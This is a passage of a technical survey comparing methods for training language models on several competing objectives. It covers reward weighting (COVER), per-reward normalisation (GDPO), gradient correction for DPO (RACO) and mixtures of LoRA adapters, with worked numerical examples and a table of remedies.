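| 0.40 | 74 | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The highest target raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but reduced conciseness somewhat. The accuracy specialist improved from 0.020 to 0.535, so the share of that gain retained rose from 66% to 81%.

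It is less clear that the covariance signal caused this improvement. The smoothed covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.20 or more, and COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. At the best setting, COVER worked much like a fixed schedule that kept shifting weight towards accuracy. A developer could have used such a schedule without measuring covariance, or simply given accuracy more weight from the start.

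Lu and Jiang tested fixed weights on IFEval. Holding the weights at COVER's averages gave a lower instruction-following score than COVER (0.676 vs. 0.714) but a higher helpfulness score (0.764 vs. 0.729). Equal weights scored within 0.03 of COVER on every objective. COVER's trade-off between objectives on IFEval was therefore slightly different but not clearly better.

COVER's success also depends on the model and the training algorithm. On Qwen3-1.7B, it cut the fall in accuracy from 0.20 to 0.04 and had the highest final accuracy of the ten methods, 0.65. But with GRPO, it did no better than equal weights on any of the three small models, including the two Qwen2.5 models where accuracy declined. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 worked most reliably, giving a final accuracy of 0.449 compared with 0.299 for equal weights. With a target of 0.40, the best on the smaller model, accuracy averaged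 only 0.160 after 210 steps and varied widely between seeds. If developers have to tune the target for each model, they save less work by using COVER instead of tuning fixed weights.

COVER also acts slowly. On short programs, where the pass rate fell gradually, it raised the final rate from 0.424 to 0.475, still below the starting 0.565. On news summaries, coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only from 33% to 35%. Its share was 68% by the end, but coverage was 0.053, compared with 0.054 under equal weights. The summaries had by then shrunk to about four tokens, and the higher weight could not bring back the longer ones that the model had stopped producing.

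A low covariance doesn't always mean that training is neglecting an objective. On the safety data, the harmlessness reward started at 0.999 and hardly varied between responses, so its covariance was near zero. COVER raised this reward's share of the weight to about 70%, although there was almost nothing left to improve. This did no visible damage, because a reward that barely varies has little effect on training whatever its weight.

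### Normalising each reward separately

When rewards are added together, one with a wide range can dominate the total. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 for accuracy and 3 for style, and a wrong answer scores 0 for accuracy and 5 for style. Standard GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, so it favours the wrong answer, which totals 5, over the correct one, which totals 4.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward within the group before adding. For response $k$, the combined score is

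$$A_k=\sum_m\frac{r_m(y_k)-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $m$ across the responses to that prompt. A second normalisation over the whole batch stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards. In the example, each answer scores +1 on one objective and −1 on the other, so both totals are zero. The difference in scale has gone, but the objectives still disagree about which answer is better, and the developer still has to choose.

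Separate normalisation also keeps information that standard GRPO loses. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each, and each response can earn two rewards, both scored 0 or 1. The better response earns one reward on the first prompt and both on the second, while the worse response earns none on either prompt. Standard GRPO gives the better response +1 on both prompts. GDPO gives it +1 on the first and +2 on the second before batch normalisation, so earning both rewards counts for more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls it "reward collapse" when different combinations of rewards end up with the same score.

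When used to train a model to call software tools, GDPO converged better than GRPO on both the format and the correctness of the calls. A program can check both exactly. Rewards learned from human preferences are noisier, and normalising each reward separately could amplify the noise. If a reward model scores two responses 0.500 and 0.501, normalisation turns the scores into −1 and +1, the same as for a clear failure and a clear success.

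GDPO also responds to a hard objective faster than COVER does. If one answer in 16 is correct, GDPO immediately gives it an accuracy score of about +3.9, whereas COVER raises the weight on accuracy over many steps. This speed might help when an objective collapses early. Neither method can help if all 16 answers are wrong, because the accuracy reward then gives the model nothing to learn from.

### Changing the direction of the gradient

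Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply a modified form of CAGrad to DPO. Their method, RACO, uses a separate set of preference labels for each objective. It computes the gradient $g_i$ of each objective's DPO loss and combines them with the user's weights $w_i$ to get $g_0=\sum_iw_ig_i$. Weighted DPO would step against $g_0$. RACO first adds a correction that favours whichever objective would otherwise improve least:

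$$g=g_0+c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{\tilde G}{\lVert\tilde G\rVert},\qquad \tilde G=\sum_i\min(p_i,w_i)\,g_i$$

The mixing weights $p_i$ come from CAGrad, and $c$, which is below 1, limits the size of the correction.

For example, let $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.6,0.8)$, with user weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so that $g_0=(0.68,0.16)$. With a step size of 0.01, weighted DPO lowers the first loss by about 0.007 but raises the second by 0.003. CAGrad with $c=0.4$ puts the whole correction on the second objective, which gives a gradient of about (0.51, 0.38). The same step size then lowers the first loss by 0.005 and leaves the second almost unchanged.

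The $\min(p_i,w_i)$ in the formula clips the mixing weights to stop the correction from favouring a low-priority objective too much. If CAGrad chose mixing weights of 0.3 and 0.7, clipping would leave the first unchanged and reduce the second to 0.2. RACO rescales the result, so only the ratio matters, and the second objective's share falls from 70% to 40%. But when the whole correction goes to one objective, as in the example above, clipping has no effect because rescaling restores the same direction.

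Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO's training settles is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. RACO is therefore consistent with the user's weights, but the theory gives no general reason to expect a better final model than weighted DPO could reach. Any advantage has to come from how training proceeds, such as settling at a better stationary point or making more progress before training stops.

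### Results on summaries and safety

The first experiment used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had labelled the better summary, and a program marked the shorter one as more concise. The two labels disagreed in 60% of pairs. Chen and colleagues tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with five weightings, and compared RACO with weighted DPO and AMoPO, another method that trains directly on several sets of preferences.

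RACO gave the best trade-offs between quality and conciseness on both models. With 80% of the weight on quality, all three methods improved quality on the Llama model, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Each objective's score was the average of $\sigma(\log\pi(y^+)-\log\pi(y^-))$ over 2,000 held-out pairs, where $y^+$ is the response that the objective prefers. When the two labels disagree, a pair's scores for quality and conciseness add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. RACO's improvement on both objectives must therefore come at least partly from pairs where the labels agree.

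Chen and colleagues also used judge models to score summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts, written by models trained for quality and faithfulness to the post. RACO again gave the best trade-offs. For the helpful and harmless preferences in BeaverTails, they compared responses from Qwen and Gemma models, using GPT-5.1 as a judge that prioritized harmlessness. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won more than half of the comparisons against both baselines on all four models. With more weight on harmlessness, it sometimes lost, winning only 43% of comparisons in one case. In those settings, its responses remained more helpful but were slightly less harmless.

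Clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and made little difference when the weights were equal. Chen and colleagues also had to tune the correction limit $c$, using 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models. A fair comparison would give weighted DPO a similar search over its own settings, such as the learning rate. All the models compared were jointly tuned, so the results show better compromises but do not measure how much of a specialist model's gain the joint models kept.

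RACO needs a separate gradient for every objective at each step. Weighted DPO can add the losses and compute one gradient, so with two objectives RACO does roughly twice as much gradient computation. It must also hold the gradients in memory long enough to combine them. For a model with eight billion trainable weights, each extra gradient takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per value, which is manageable for two objectives but hard to accommodate for ten. COVER and GDPO avoid this extra computation and memory because they work with rewards. For a developer who has only preference pairs, weighted DPO is the less demanding alternative to RACO.

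### Routed adapters and mixtures of adapters

A developer can also reduce interference by giving tasks separate weights. A routed system picks one LoRA adapter for each request. A mixture of adapters instead uses several at once, in proportions that depend on the input:

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_ig_i(x)\,B_iA_ix$$

The gates $g_i(x)$ are numbers between 0 and 1, usually computed by a small network trained with the adapters. If one gate is 1 and the rest are 0, the mixture becomes a routed adapter.

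The gates limit how much training for one task affects another. Suppose they weight two adapters 0.9 and 0.1 for coding prompts, and 0.1 and 0.9 for safety prompts. A coding update changes the first adapter nine times as much as the second, but safety prompts make little use of the first. If the tasks' inputs and gradients are otherwise alike and the gates stay fixed, the update's effect on a safety prompt is proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and its effect on another coding prompt is proportional to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Interference is therefore 22% as large as the intended effect, compared with 100% for a single shared adapter.

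This separation occurs only if the gates mix the adapters in different proportions for different tasks. If two objectives apply to the same prompt, the gates receive the same input for both, so a mixture can't resolve the conflict unless the input also specifies which objective the user cares about.

Routing errors reduce the benefit of separate adapters. A router choosing between the mathematics and science adapters from *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* would score about 54.0% on the mathematics problems if it chose correctly for 90% of them and errors were equally likely on every problem. It would then retain 89% of the mathematics adapter's gain.

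Separate adapters also add trainable weights, which can make the comparison with a shared adapter unfair. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, four rank-8 adapters have 262,144 trainable weights, the same as one rank-32 adapter. Comparing them with one rank-8 adapter would not show how much of the benefit came from separation and how much from extra capacity. In the Janus-Pro experiment, separate adapters preserved the whole gain in understanding, but if each had the same rank as the joint adapter, together they had twice as many trainable weights.

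Maziarz and colleagues matched capacity in their early experiment, and unrelated tasks still did better with separate blocks. However, the tasks were synthetic and the training was ordinary supervised learning. To test the idea on preference data, researchers could tune one rank-32 adapter on four tasks with well-tuned fixed task weights, then train a mixture of four rank-8 adapters on the same pairs for the same number of steps, including the router's parameters in the mixture's size. Training a separate rank-32 adapter for each task would show how much gain was available, and running the mixture with the correct adapter chosen by hand would show how much routing errors reduced performance.

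### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Evidence for it | First remedy to try | What the remedy can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal scale | One task's gradients or rewards are much larger | Tune fixed weights, or normalise the rewards | Make an ineffective task useful |
| Competing objectives | Labels or rewards favour opposite responses to the same prompt | Choose weights openly, or add responses that satisfy both | Give everyone their preferred response |
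| Forgetting | An earlier skill declines when its data is absent | Replay, a penalty on changes, or projection | Protect skills that the chosen data does not cover |
| Limited capacity | The gap persists with tuned weights but shrinks in a larger model | A higher adapter rank or separate adapters | Resolve opposite labels for the same input |

Unequal scale is the easiest cause to check, because a developer can measure gradient lengths and reward ranges before a full training run. But a large imbalance may not explain the whole drop in score, as the Janus-Pro experiment showed. If correcting the scale doesn't restore the score, the developer should look for another cause.

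When objectives compete, the right method depends on whether the model already produces good compromises. If it sometimes writes answers that are both accurate and short, for example, better reward weights can make those answers more common. If it never does, new examples may help more than combining the same rewards differently. When users want opposite answers, telling the model which group it is serving avoids the trade-off in worst-group objectives.

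Reducing forgetting requires data or constraints from the earlier training stage. AutoMixAlign and COVER can respond only to the tasks and objectives they measure, so neither would detect a decline in arithmetic during training on safety pairs alone. A developer could add the old preference pairs as another AutoMixAlign task, which would amount to replay with adjustable weights.

To test whether limited capacity contributes to negative transfer, a developer can retrain both the joint model and the specialists at the same higher adapter rank. If the gap between them narrows, capacity was probably part of the problem. The specialists must be retrained because extra capacity may improve them too, so a higher joint score alone would not show less negative transfer.
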